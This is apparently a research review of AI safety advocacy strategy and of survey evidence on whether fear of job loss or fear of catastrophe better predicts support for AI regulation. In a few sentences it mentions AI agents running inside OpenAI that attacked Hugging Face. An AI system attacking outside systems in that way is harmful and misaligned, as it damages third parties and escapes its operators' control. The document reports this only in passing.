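The first two reasons seem sound, and they fit Navigator's October poll, in which jobs and the economy came well ahead of AI. It is less certain that one worry about AI crowds out another, because attention to AI can grow. People who start reading about AI after a layoff could go on to learn about its other dangers, which is roughly the spillover Trippenbach and colleagues hope for. Survey experiments can test whether raising one worry pushes out the other.

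Events haven't properly tested Leicht's prediction yet. US unemployment was still low in the summer of 2026, as Jordan Schneider remarked on his podcast ChinaTalk. That September, a resignation over the danger of extinction reached a huge audience, so worry about jobs had not stopped people from paying attention to that danger. It is unclear whether they would still pay attention to it during a sudden wave of layoffs.

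### Three options, each with a cost

If jobs do take over, Leicht thinks safety advocates will have to choose where to stand.

Safety advocates could ally with the workers and industries that AI threatens, as they did with SAG-AFTRA over the California bill SB 1047. Together they could push for a slowdown, but officials who favour the technology would then see safety as one more attempt to stop it. The alliance may also tie safety to one party. In August 2025 Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, expected Democrats to run against AI and big tech on jobs while Republicans tried to hold their coalition together.

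Safety advocates could instead ally with the companies building AI. Many advocates believe that advanced AI could make the world wonderful if it goes well, so on that point they are closer to the companies than to the unions. When Leicht wrote, the companies also had supporters in the White House. But if voters turned against AI, the companies' allies would lose public support too.

By spring 2026, this second option had become less attractive. David Sacks, Leicht's main example of an official whom safety advocates might hope to persuade, had stepped down as White House AI czar and launched a campaign fund. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that he blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Advocates who had avoided the unions to stay on good terms with Sacks would have gained little.

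Or they could stay out and offer technical policies to anyone who will listen. This avoids both kinds of backlash, but nobody may care enough to pass the policies. Leicht accepts that officials won't quietly agree to a development slowdown or a large international organisation, because these would do them too much political harm. Also, if just a few groups openly pick a side, the opposing party will stop believing that the rest are neutral.

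McCoy's point that organised groups will shape whatever Congress passes applies most strongly here. If safety groups stayed out, unions, parents' groups and the industry would settle what goes into the law. That is a good reason to take part, but it doesn't show that safety groups would get much by joining a coalition in which everyone else is bigger. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* (2026) calls safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the anti-AI coalition, and quotes Leicht's explanation that environmental and labour groups have larger lobbies and more voters behind them.

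### The case against a movement

In September 2025, Leicht went further in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, arguing that advocates couldn't steer a mass movement and that trying to build one would damage the two assets they already have, public support and the credibility of their experts.

Leicht thinks movements are hard to steer because people join them for broad ideas and specific demands, and feel betrayed when the demands change. AI safety demands have to change as the technology changes. If a movement had formed around halting AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around rules for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations, its main demand would have been unworkable by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths. Nobody can see the risk of extinction fall,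 so the leaders of an AI movement would have no agreed measure to justify changing its demands.

Some apparent victories might make things worse. For example, a movement could celebrate a company's decision not to release a powerful model, while the company kept using it internally with less outside scrutiny.

Leicht expects more popular causes to take over. Most people who dislike AI aren't thinking about loss of control, so a growing movement would fill up with people angry about inequality, the environment or big tech. Politicians could then satisfy them with rules that do little about catastrophe. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, made a similar prediction in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, citing data centres' water use as an issue the two sides already struggle to agree on.

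Leicht uses Brexit as his comparison. The Leave campaign united many kinds of Eurosceptic behind one demand, and he thinks its energy was hard to redirect afterwards. A commenter on the essay drew the opposite lesson, that changing demands need not weaken a movement. Less than a decade later, much the same coalition had reassembled behind the same leader, with new demands and the complaint that elites had thwarted Brexit. The commenter thought this might make Leicht's worry worse, though, since demands that keep growing rarely produce good policy. A movement's founders also may not get to choose its new demands.

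PauseAI's answer is a single demand that is hard to misread. Miller points out that the policy is in the group's name, whereas a goal like "environmental justice" can come to mean almost anything. The clear demand lets PauseAI US run what its organising director calls a big tent, open to anyone who accepts the group's solutions, whatever their worry about AI. But sharing a demand hasn't prevented a split. In a forum discussion titled *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one participant praised Holly Elmore, who leads the American group, for publicly judging the morality of individuals. If two organisations with the same name and demand can fall out, a coalition with unions and parents' groups will be even harder to steer.

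Leicht thinks public support is at risk because politicians treat protest as a sign of what other voters think. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht believes this was because the opposition looked genuine. If funders had visibly organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturfing (a paid campaign made to look spontaneous).

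The video campaigns give opponents some material for this. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. But Sacks and the industry's campaign funds already call the whole field "doomers", so safety groups may not gain much by holding back.

Sherman was furious about the essay. In a comment beneath it, he wrote that keeping the public out was the worst idea in AI safety, and that people trust their neighbours far more than experts. He had come to the cause from outside, without anyone recruiting him. Leicht replied that he had no objection to people like Sherman, only to organisations that manufacture them, and that if the public was as ready as Sherman said, nobody needed to build a movement. That conclusion seems hasty, since unions had to be organised too, and most politicians still take their members seriously.

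Experts could be discredited by their association with protesters. Protests get more coverage than policy papers, so the public could come to know AI safety through a movement's worst moment. Researchers disagree about the effects of a cause's most confrontational activists, known as its radical flank. Social Change Lab, which studies protest, credits Insulate Britain, an unpopular group that blocked roads, with making home insulation a political issue and helping moderate groups win policy changes. Leicht accepts that this can happen when the public sees moderates and radicals as separate, but doubts that it would for AI safety, where the same donors may fund both.

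The 2026 Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman's home is the kind of event he had in mind. OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and a blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed Soares and Yudkowsky's book. But the Transformer op-ed that called for a broader movement cited the same attack as support. It argued that a small technical community had raised the alarm about extinction before building a coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into ordinary politics. A single attack isn't enough evidence to show which explanation is right.

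Leicht isn't against campaigning on jobs as such. He would like to see narrow groups that actually represent somebody, such as workers worried about automation or artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress on laws against AI-generated child abuse material. Unlike Sherman, he would have these groups pursue their own concerns and wouldn't expect them to turn into a movement against extinction.

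### Leicht's position in 2026

Leicht kept most of these views in 2026. The subtitle of a March post in *Threading the Needle*, listed in Leicht (2026), calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics". In April, he questioned in *Seductive Salience* whether it is a win for safety when Bernie Sanders talks about the issue. That summer, after the Hugging Face break-in, he told ChinaTalk that he still doubted catastrophic risk would become a major political issue, because few accidents are frightening enough to move voters without also being disasters.

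He also made a new argument against a broad coalition for a pause. When ChinaTalk's host suggested that 10% unemployment might make a pause possible, Leicht answered that it would pause deployment, meaning the use of AI in workplaces, but not development. People who fear for their jobs want AI to be less widespread, but they have no particular reason to object if a company keeps building stronger systems and uses them only internally. Someone worried about loss of control would consider those internal systems the most dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, were running inside OpenAI.

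He moved closer to his opponents on two points, or at least said things they could use. He thought a modest, coordinated slowdown might be a good idea, with companies shifting some of their computing power from training new models to running existing ones. He also thought a fairly broad group of voters might support slowing AI by making data centres harder to build, though he wasn't sure this would make anyone safer. Like McCoy, he expected the next Congress to feel it had to do something about AI.

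Leicht didn't think safety advocates needed public pressure to get useful measures adopted. Senior officials were already alarmed about AI-assisted cyberattacks, partly because banks had taken their fears to the Treasury, and he believed these officials could adopt them with little public attention. He worried that popular anger would instead produce strict rules for released models, which would encourage companies to keep their strongest models in-house.

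### Where the camps disagree about facts

This dispute is partly about honesty and who should have a say in the future of AI, but much of it depends on factual questions.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Do people who join over jobs or copyright later come to worry about extinction? | Side roads can work | Name extinction from the start |
| Does attention to jobs reduce attention to catastrophic risk? | A jobs campaign could hurt safety | The two campaigns can run together |
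| Do legislators respond to a plain warning of extinction as well as to a milder one? | There is little reason to soften it | Everyday harms are the better way in |
| Would people who fear for their jobs accept a halt to deployment while development continued? | A broad coalition for a pause will be fragile | Unions and safety groups want much the same thing |
| Do politicians discount public support once they know that funders helped to organise it? | Building a movement is risky | The astroturfing charge does little harm |
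| Can useful safety rules pass without strong public pressure? | Quiet expert work may be enough | Somebody has to build a constituency |

The first question would be easy to study. PauseAI could ask new members why they joined, then ask them again a year later and try to reach those who had left. ControlAI could help answer the third by publishing how many legislators it approached about deepfakes and how many about extinction. The fifth is harder, because a senator who dislikes a bill has a reason to call its supporters astroturf whether or not the senator believes it.

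The last question probably matters most, and the camps answer it differently because they want different rules. Leicht wants measures that worried officials could adopt now. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt, so *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* proposes building a global constituency for one. A Treasury secretary couldn't arrange a worldwide halt quietly, even if very frightened. Whether humanity needs a halt depends on how hard advanced AI is to control, not on public opinion.

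## Which worry better predicts support for regulation

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they fear AI will destroy jobs, whether they fear it will cause a catastrophe, and whether they support slowing AI development. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Invented group | People | Back a slowdown | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear job loss | 800 | 560 | 70% |
| Don't fear job loss | 200 | 130 | 65% |
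| Fear catastrophe | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| Don't fear catastrophe | 600 | 350 | 58% |

Fear of catastrophe predicts support for an AI slowdown better than fear of job loss does, although twice as many people fear job loss. Support differs by 27 points between people who fear catastrophe and people who don't, but by only 5 points between people who fear job loss and people who don't.

Fear of catastrophe predicts support for regulation better than fear of job loss does. Among the 690 supporters, 81% fear job loss and 49% fear catastrophe. Among the other 310 people, 77% fear job loss, but only 19% fear catastrophe. A campaigner who spoke only to supporters would get the opposite impression, because more of them fear job loss than catastrophe.

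Job-loss anxiety may still be important, because a very common worry can make a policy much more popular and yet barely help predict who supports it. If everyone feared for jobs, and that fear were the only reason a slowdown was popular, there would be no one without the fear to compare them with.

Even the 5-point difference may have nothing to do with jobs. Suppose that 380 of the 400 people who fear catastrophe also fear job loss. The same sample could then divide like this:

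| Invented group | People | Back a slowdown | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear both | 380 | 323 | 85% |
| Fear only job loss | 420 | 237 | 56% |
| Fear only catastrophe | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Fear neither | 180 | 113 | 63% |

Among people who fear catastrophe, fear for jobs makes no difference to support for a slowdown. Among everyone else, those who fear for jobs are slightly less likely to support one. People who fear for jobs looked more supportive in the first table only because 48% of them also fear catastrophe, compared with 10% of people who don't fear for jobs. The same overlap could explain the CBS News finding that people who expect fewer jobs are more likely to want AI restricted.

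### Why a regression may not settle it

A regression makes this kind of comparison for many factors at once. It works badly when few people have one worry without the other. In the invented sample, only 20 people fear catastrophe but not job loss. If three of them changed their minds about a slowdown, support in that group would move by 15 percentage points.

If the two worries have a correlation of $r$, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always rise and fall together, the uncertainty around each worry's coefficient grows by a factor of

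$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

If the two worries have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty in each one's estimated effect is 15% larger than if they were uncorrelated, which hardly matters. At a correlation of 0.9, the uncertainty more than doubles, and a researcher would need about five times as many respondents to make up for it.

Surveying more people doesn't help if the survey measures one worry better than the other. Suppose a questionnaire has one vague question about jobs and four good ones about catastrophe. The regression will then attribute some of job-loss anxiety's predictive power to catastrophic-risk concern, because the questionnaire measures that concern more accurately.

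Even a precise coefficient doesn't show that worry causes support for regulation. A hidden factor such as distrust could cause both, and people who already favour strict rules may talk up the dangers to justify those rules.

Some economic worries about AI go together with worries about catastrophe. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered American voters in October 2023 how likely and how harmful 18 possible effects of AI were, including human extinction and a disruption of the labour market with significant job losses. Voters who thought catastrophes likely also tended to think a global financial meltdown likely, with a correlation above 0.5. A financial meltdown is a different harm from job loss, though, so the overlap between worries about catastrophe and worries about jobs may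 be weaker.

Voters also thought existential harms were less likely than economic ones but would be more damaging if they happened. A regression might therefore produce different results depending on whether it used people's ratings of how likely the harms were or how damaging they would be.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked whether AI progress should speed up, stay the same, slow down or pause indefinitely. They had the data to compare the two worries as predictors, but their analysis of this question only estimated how many people chose each answer. They have published the data, so someone else could run the comparison quickly. It would reveal only a large difference between the worries, because after weighting to match the electorate, the sample is only about as precise as a random sample of 140 people.

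### Perceived risk and support for bans

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest link between a worry about AI and support for restricting it. The study surveyed 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023 and measured support for two kinds of policy. Support for slowing AI was the average of three answers about public campaigns and government regulation to slow development. Support for bans was the average of three answers about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres big enough to train it, and sentient AI.

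Their measure of perceived risk averaged people's agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements:

- AI is likely to cause human extinction.
- Robots or AIs may be harmful to me personally.
- They may be harmful to people in the USA.
- They may be harmful to future generations.

None of the four mentions jobs. The regression also included three kinds of trust, along with age, gender, race, income, education, politics and exposure to AI. Its coefficients are standardised, so each shows how far support moves, in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out answers are), when a predictor rises by one standard deviation.

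| Predictor | Slowing AI | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government to regulate AI | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be zero) |

Perceived risk is the best predictor of support for regulation. Adding it to the model raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for support for slowing AI, and from 20% to 46% for support for bans.

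This result does not clearly show that concern about catastrophic risk is the better predictor, because extinction makes up only a quarter of the scale. People also agreed with the extinction statement least, with an average of 3.86, just below the midpoint of 4. The statement about future generations averaged 5.07. Someone who expects AI to take their job could also reasonably agree that it may harm them personally, so the scale may partly measure job-loss anxiety.

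Each person also tended to answer the four statements similarly. The scale's internal consistency was 0.88, where 1 would mean that the statements all measured exactly the same thing. This implies an average correlation of roughly 0.65 between pairs of statements. People who feared extinction mostly expected other harms as well, and a single average of their answers can't show which expectation went with support for a ban.

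The format of the questions may also be one reason why perceived risk predicted support for bans better than support for slowing AI. Some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. They would score high on both perceived risk and support for bans, because agreeing with those questions always raises the score. The slowdown measure included one statement against regulation, which would partly cancel out this tendency. Bullock and colleagues ran a standard check for this sort of bias and found no sign of a serious problem, though they say the check isn't definitive.

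The choice of policies in the survey also matters. You would expect someone worried about extinction to want a ban on AI smarter than humans. If the survey had asked about limits on replacing staff with AI, a question about jobs might have predicted the answers better than these four statements.

### Occupation and job security

A much larger and more recent survey includes a question about risk and a measure of people's work, but it too lacks a question about job-loss anxiety. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.28 on a scale from 1 to 7.

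One question measured perceived risk by asking whether AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society. People who leaned towards risk scored 0.63 points higher on support for regulation than people who leaned towards opportunity, with other factors held fixed. The standard error was 0.07, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

People who chose the midpoint scored 0.21 points lower on support for regulation than those who saw AI as an opportunity. If support simply rose with worry, they would have scored between that group and the more worried one. Perhaps many of them hadn't thought much about AI and had no strong view on regulating it.

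Education and income also predicted support, with a difference of 0.66 points between high and low education and 0.62 points between high and low income. The whole model explained only 15% of the variation in support. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this analysis before collecting the data and describe it as exploratory.

Occupation barely predicted support for regulation. Compared with people outside the labour force, professionals and managers scored 0.08 points lower, skilled non-manual workers 0.01 lower and manual workers 0.09 lower. All three differences were about the size of their standard errors or smaller. With a sample this big, a large difference between these groups is unlikely.

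Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that concern about losing jobs to AI is broadly shared rather than concentrated in particular occupations. They may be right, but they did not measure this concern, so their result would look the same if the concern had nothing to do with support for regulation.

Occupation is a poor substitute for measuring the worry itself. The category of professionals and managers includes translators, much of whose work AI can already do, and surgeons, most of whose work it can't. Even within one occupation, people disagree about what AI will do. Travis M. tried to predict Americans' overall concern about AI from 12 characteristics. Together they explained only 8% of the variation, and three of them, class, income and education, were not useful predictors.

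The result counts against a simple self-interest explanation, because people outside the labour force have no current job to lose but supported regulation about as much as workers did. In the same survey's conjoint experiment, however, people who expected AI at work to affect them badly had a stronger preference for safety over innovation. People's expectations about work may therefore matter even though their type of job doesn't.

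A survey in New Zealand comes closer to measuring fear for one's own job. According to *New Zealanders respond to strict regulation of artificial intelligence*, a summary of a journal article, about 48,000 people said whether they supported strict regulation of AI. Their answers had no significant relationship with how secure they felt in their current job. Even a weak relationship should have been visible in a sample that large.

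People can feel insecure at work for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a failing employer, which would make any link between job insecurity and support for regulation harder to detect. A measure of people's own circumstances will also miss most job-loss anxiety, which is about jobs across society. Still, the two surveys together give good reason to doubt that fear for one's *own* job strongly predicts support for regulation, but they leave open whether worry about everyone's jobs does.

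### A model that includes both worries

Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, put a job worry and a control worry into the same model, using a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany from June 2023. The model is a Bayesian network rather than a regression. It maps which answers depend on which others, and an arrow from one answer to another means that knowing the first helps to predict the second.

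They fitted one network to the whole sample. It included agreement with the statement that AI will become uncontrollable, but no matching question about fear of job loss. The closest was a hopeful statement that AI would ease labour shortages, so this network can't compare the two worries. It does show how fear of losing control might lead to support for legislation:

1. People who feared that AI would become uncontrollable were more likely to think the planned EU rules too weak. Among those who strongly agreed that it would, 48% said the rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly disagreed.
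2. People's views of the EU rules then helped to predict whether they wanted legal requirements for AI at all. Of those who thought the EU rules too weak, 93% did. So did 92% of those who found them appropriate and 73% of those who found them too strict.

Multiplying these percentages through the network gives about 91% support for legal requirements among people with the strongest fear of uncontrollable AI, and 88% among people with the least. The three-point difference is tiny, but there wasn't room for a much bigger one because about 90% of all respondents said yes. A yes-or-no question also can't separate people who want light regulation from people who want a ban.

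Cremaschi and colleagues report that fear of uncontrollable AI accounts for 87.7% of the variance in people's views of the EU rules. That figure is far too high to describe individual answers. When calculated from the paper's percentages, the share of variation in who called the rules too weak that this fear accounts for is about 9%. The reported shares are more useful for ranking the factors in the network than for judging how well any of them predicts a person's views.

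The comparison between jobs and control comes from a second network, which covers only people who saw AI as a risk or as both a risk and an opportunity. Interviewers asked them to explain why, and Cremaschi and colleagues grouped the explanations into five themes. One was job loss and dehumanised workplaces, and another was loss of control, autonomy or freedom.

Neither the jobs theme nor the control theme helped to predict support for legal requirements. Both had a share of 0.0%, compared with 57.1% for people's view of the EU rules and 21.4% for the party they planned to vote for. The jobs theme was slightly better than the control theme at predicting views of the EU rules, at 1.9% against 0.1%, but age had a far larger share, at 85.1%.

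This tie is weak evidence that the two worries matter equally. Everyone in the second network already thought AI was risky, so it mostly lacked people with neither worry, who would have been the most useful comparison. Respondents could also mention jobs to an interviewer without being very worried about them and, as with Pew's open answers, mention control without fearing an AI that escapes its operators.

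A better test would be to ask everyone how worried they are about job losses and about catastrophe, using the same scale for both, and then ask whether they support a policy that divides people, such as a pause in AI development.

### What an average hides

Some surveys ask about both worries and average the answers into one scale. Averaging makes the scale more reliable, but the combined score can't show which worry better predicts support for regulation.

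In the regression equation from the start of this report, $b_J$ was the coefficient on job-loss anxiety and $b_C$ the coefficient on catastrophic-risk concern. Suppose a researcher replaces the two worries with their average. In the simplest case, where the answers to both questions are equally spread out, the coefficient on the average is

$$b_{\text{average}} = b_J + b_C$$

The published result therefore doesn't show how much each worry contributes. If the coefficient is 0.4, each worry could contribute 0.2, or job-loss anxiety could contribute all 0.4 and catastrophic-risk concern nothing, or the reverse. One could also contribute 0.6 and the other −0.2, in which case one worry would predict more support for regulation and the other less.

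In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) used a scale of this kind in a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated how strongly they agreed that AI was likely to cause widespread unemployment, risked taking control over people's lives, and would help parties manipulate voters, and that its unchecked development could threaten humanity's existence. Someone who gave unemployment a 7 and the threat to humanity a 1 would have the same average as someone who did the opposite, if their other two answers matched.

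The survey's main outcome was support for military uses of AI, not for regulation. Jungherr and colleagues had predicted that people who saw more risk would be less supportive, but each extra point on the risk scale was associated with 0.10 points more support, on a scale from 1 to 7.

They suggest that people who think AI is dangerous may want their own country's military to have it before a rival's does, or that a high risk score may simply identify people who think AI is important. The first explanation seems more likely for someone worried about AI's power than for someone worried about unemployment, but we can't tell from the average score whether these groups differed. Since respondents answered the four questions separately, an obvious next step would be to rerun the analysis with each question as its own predictor.

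*Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), a study of American attitudes, averages even less similar worries, including a threat to one's job and having a robot recommend one's cancer treatment. A scale like this may measure general concern about AI well, but it can't show whether someone who opposes further AI development is worried about their job or their medical care.

### Distrust, personality and general unease

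Neither worry may be the real source of support. Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that trust might matter a lot, but also that it can be hard to interpret.

Trust in government, taken on its own, went with less support for slowing AI, with a correlation of −0.28 on the survey's most direct question. In the regression, it went with slightly more support, with a coefficient of 0.08. These results can both be right because people who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies and the technology itself, and people who trusted those wanted less regulation. The regression holds these other kinds of trust fixed, so it compares people who trust companies and the technology equally but governments unequally. Among them, it makes sense that those with more trust in government would be more willing to let it regulate.

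So a campaigner looking for supporters of a slowdown should look among people who distrust the government. A campaigner who relied on the positive coefficient would mistakenly look among people who trust it.

Distrust of AI companies is a more serious rival to the two worries as a predictor of support for regulation. In Bullock and colleagues' model without perceived risk, trust in the companies had a coefficient of −0.27 for support for slowing AI. Adding perceived risk shrank the coefficient to −0.14 and eliminated the link between trust in the companies and opposition to bans.

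Distrust may come first. People who think a company will put profit before safety would expect its products to do harm, and so want to restrict them. But people might also fear AI first and then come to distrust whoever builds it. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because both produce the same pattern of answers.

Whether distrust or fear comes first matters for the dispute over alliances. If distrust comes first, McCoy's attacks on unaccountable billionaires might win more support for a slowdown than warnings about jobs or extinction. If fear comes first, those attacks would mostly appeal to people who are already frightened.

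The larger international survey gives less reason to think that distrust explains support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high trust in technology firms were, if anything, slightly more likely to say that AI requires regulation, by 0.13 points with a standard error of 0.08. The two surveys asked about different things, since someone can trust Google, want rules for AI and still oppose a ban. They also covered different countries and were conducted more than two years apart. Distrust may predict support for stopping AI better than support for regulating it, but that is a guess based on two surveys.

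Personality is harder to explain as a result of fearing AI, because people's personalities mostly formed before they had heard of ChatGPT. In the New Zealand survey, support for strict regulation rose with neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious and upset), agreeableness, and honesty-humility, and fell with openness to new experiences.

An anxious person might therefore worry about unemployment, worry about extinction and want strict rules, without any of the three causing the others. It is unclear how much of the support for regulation this could explain, because the summary doesn't give the strength of the relationships. With 48,000 respondents, even a very weak relationship can be statistically significant.

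People may also have a general feeling about AI that affects all their answers. In the German survey, 64% of those who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier also strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23% of those who strongly agreed. There is no obvious logical link between the two questions, because a very useful machine could also be very hard to control.

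Travis M.'s survey suggests a way to separate this general unease from particular fears. Participants rated 16 worries, and on average they were at least somewhat concerned about 15 of them. Job loss ranked fourth, and handing more and more control to AIs ranked seventh. Travis M. averaged the ratings to measure overall concern, but a researcher could also compare people who have the same average but rated different worries highest.

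Some people worry about AI mostly because of jobs, and others mostly because they fear losing control to it. If the second group is more likely to back a pause than equally worried people in the first, then the particular fear matters, and so does which one campaigners talk about. If both groups are equally likely to back a pause, general unease probably explains most of their support.

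## What happens when people are told AI will take jobs

Survey experiments, unlike regressions, can test whether worry about jobs causes people to support AI regulation. Several research teams have told randomly chosen participants that AI will take jobs, or shown them what it can do, and then asked all participants what the government should do. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. They generally didn't warn another group about extinction, so they can't show which warning increases support for regulation more.

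### A politician's speech

The largest experiment involved 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy, just before the American election of November 2024. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, gave about 3,300 of them nothing to read and the rest one of three short speeches by an imaginary politician:

- The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse working conditions, with the benefits going to "tech tycoons", and promised to protect workers.
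- The optimistic speech predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI.
- The balanced speech called the future uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to promote AI and protect workers.

Respondents had to answer questions about the speech correctly before they could continue, so they followed it far more closely than most voters follow a real one.

Among people who read no speech, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic speech raised this share by 6.7 percentage points. Respondents also gave two arguments for their answer, and the pessimistic speech raised the share who mentioned job losses by 12.1 points, though some may just have repeated what they had read. The balanced speech raised the two shares by 4.0 and 5.5 points.

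The optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention by 2.6 points and mentions of job losses by 2.9. The evidence for the drop in demand for intervention is weak. Battiston and colleagues write that the result holds without adjusting for respondents' backgrounds, but in their unadjusted test, chance alone would produce a difference that large almost one time in ten.

The pessimistic speech raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy and 6.3 in the United States. In Germany, the increase was only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance.

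"Intervention" could mean anything from banning an AI system to subsidising it, so these results don't mean that 6.7% more people wanted AI regulated. The job warning had a much smaller effect when respondents chose from a list of nine policies. One group of policies combined stronger regulation of AI and social media with breaking up big technology companies. Among the 10,877 people who passed an attention check, support for these policies rose by 2.5 points after the pessimistic speech, 2.4 after the optimistic one and 4.8 after the balanced one.

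Support for regulation therefore rose as much after a speech promising to push AI forward as after one about disappearing jobs. Perhaps reading any speech made people think about the subject a little longer and select more options, since support for redistribution and education also rose after all three. The clearest exception was a tax on robots, a policy aimed directly at job losses, which had about four points more support after the pessimistic speech than after the optimistic one. This is discouraging for campaigners like Sherman, who hope that concern about jobs will lead people to support wider AI rules.

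Besides warning of job losses, the pessimistic speech attacked tech tycoons and promised government action, so some of the 6.7 points may come from resentment of the rich or approval of the promise. The speech didn't make people think their own jobs were in more danger, so if it worked through fear, the fear was mostly for other people's jobs.

### Would they sign a petition?

Respondents then saw three petitions on Change.org, a petition website, each matching one of the speeches. They could say they were willing to sign one or none. Among those who had read no speech, 45% were willing to sign one.

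According to the paper's title and abstract, politicising AI reduces mobilisation, but in the introduction Battiston and colleagues attribute the fall of about three points only to the speeches that weren't pessimistic. The detailed results support the introduction. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with reading no speech, and an asterisk marks results that could easily be due to chance.

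| Speech | Would sign any petition | Pessimistic petition | Balanced petition | Optimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +0.8* | +0.9* | +0.8* | −0.9* |
| Balanced | −3.5 | −1.4* | +1.3* | −3.4 |
| Optimistic | −3.0 | −2.3 | +0.6* | −1.3* |

The pessimistic speech, the closest to what a jobs campaign would say, had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. Allowing for the margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 1.7 points to a rise of about 3.3. Talking about job losses didn't put people off. It persuaded more people that politicians should act, but didn't make many of them more willing to ask for action.

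The optimistic speech mainly made people less willing to sign the pessimistic petition, presumably because they had just heard that AI would create jobs and saw less reason to protest.

The balanced speech mostly reduced support for the *optimistic* petition, which does little harm to the case for regulating AI. But campaigns about job loss may still have reason to worry. A real candidate who predicts mass unemployment will soon face an opponent who predicts new jobs, and voters will hear both. If that leaves them unsure, a public argument about jobs could produce fewer activists than a one-sided warning would. However, two politicians fighting is very different from one calmly presenting both sides, and a fight might stir people up more.

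About 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% (320 people) signed one on the website. Just over half of these signatures went to the balanced petition and 36% to the pessimistic one. The researchers couldn't match signatures to speeches, so it is unclear whether the pessimistic speech produced any.

People over 65 did respond to the pessimistic speech. Their willingness to sign a petition rose by 6.7 points, all of it from the pessimistic petition. Most people that age have retired and have no job to lose, while manual workers, who do, became no more willing to sign. Battiston and colleagues examined a dozen subgroups, so a few results will look striking by chance, but this one fits the other signs that people were worrying about jobs across society.

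The effects on policy views didn't last. Between December 2024 and January 2025, the researchers questioned 2,991 of the respondents again. They found no differences between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any policy.

### Forecasts and news stories

People might care more about job losses if they thought the losses were close. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested this idea in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. Three groups read that experts expected AI to become able to replace people in jobs ranging from software engineering to nursing. The expected date was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, while a control group got no date. Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, said how worried they were, and said whether they supported limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal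 basic income.

Bringing the date closer generally didn't increase worry or support for any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, people who had read a forecast were more concerned about technology causing unemployment, but their policy preferences hadn't changed.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) found that only the most distant forecast, 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss when each date was analyzed separately. The researchers suggest that people may have found that date easier to believe. If so, campaigners who say that mass unemployment is only a year or two away may cause less worry, at least until it looks plausible. But the pattern could also be due to chance, because one group can reach statistical significance while another with almost the same answers narrowly misses it.

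The experiment doesn't rule out a small effect on support for policies. If the four groups were the same size and half the control group supported a policy, the comparison between everyone who read a forecast and everyone who didn't would have a margin of error of about 4.6 points. A change as large as the 6.7 points Battiston and colleagues found would probably have been detected, but a change of two or three points could easily have been missed.

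The two experiments agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, telling people about job losses made them think or worry more about jobs. In the one experiment that asked, it also raised demand for politicians to do something. But it made little difference to people's views on particular policies. Zhang had found much the same in earlier work. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports that Zhang's information about automation, whether general or about particular jobs, changed people's beliefs about the risk but not the policies they wanted.

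News about specific kinds of work did have some effect on support for regulation. In *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, Heinrich and Witko (2025) had people read about technology's impact on either routine, repetitive work or white-collar work that involves thinking, while a placebo group read neither. Heinrich and Witko expected both kinds of news to raise support for regulation, especially among people who did the kind of work in the story.

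On average, people responded only modestly to the news about AI. Those who knew more about technology responded strongly, and in the direction Heinrich and Witko had predicted. Maybe they could picture how AI would do the work, while everyone else saw only a vague prediction. If that's right, news about job losses should become more persuasive as people learn what AI can do.

This result calls for caution because Heinrich and Witko couldn't randomly assign knowledge, and people who know a lot about technology probably differ from others in education and much else. In addition, Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by knowledge, although they tested people on facts such as how chatbots work (only 24% chose the right answer), which may be a different kind of knowledge.

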